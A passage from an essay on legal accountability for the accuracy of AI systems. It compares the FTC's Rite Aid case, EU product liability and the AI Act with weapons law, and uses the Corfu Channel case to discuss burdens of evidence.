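| Rite Aid's use of cameras | Failure to take reasonable measures | The company's own shops | No | The FTC |
| A product's design | Less safety than people may expect (EU) | Foreseeable use | No | Injured people, in court |
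| A high-risk system under the AI Act | "Appropriate" accuracy | Intended purpose | No | National authorities, by fines or withdrawal |

Neither the weapons ban nor these civilian rules specify an error rate. The civilian rules work better mainly because missing evidence can count against the company. Rite Aid's failure to test its system was part of the case against it. Under the new EU directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if the company refuses to disclose evidence the court has ordered it to produce. In contrast, an army is harder to accuse of using an indiscriminate weapon if it never measures its munitions' false positive rate or keeps the figure secret.

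In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, about British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice let Britain rely more freely on inference because Albania alone controlled the territory where the evidence lay. A court could reason in the same way about test files that only the weapon's owner holds. But in the same judgment the Court drew no adverse conclusion from Britain's refusal to hand over its naval orders.
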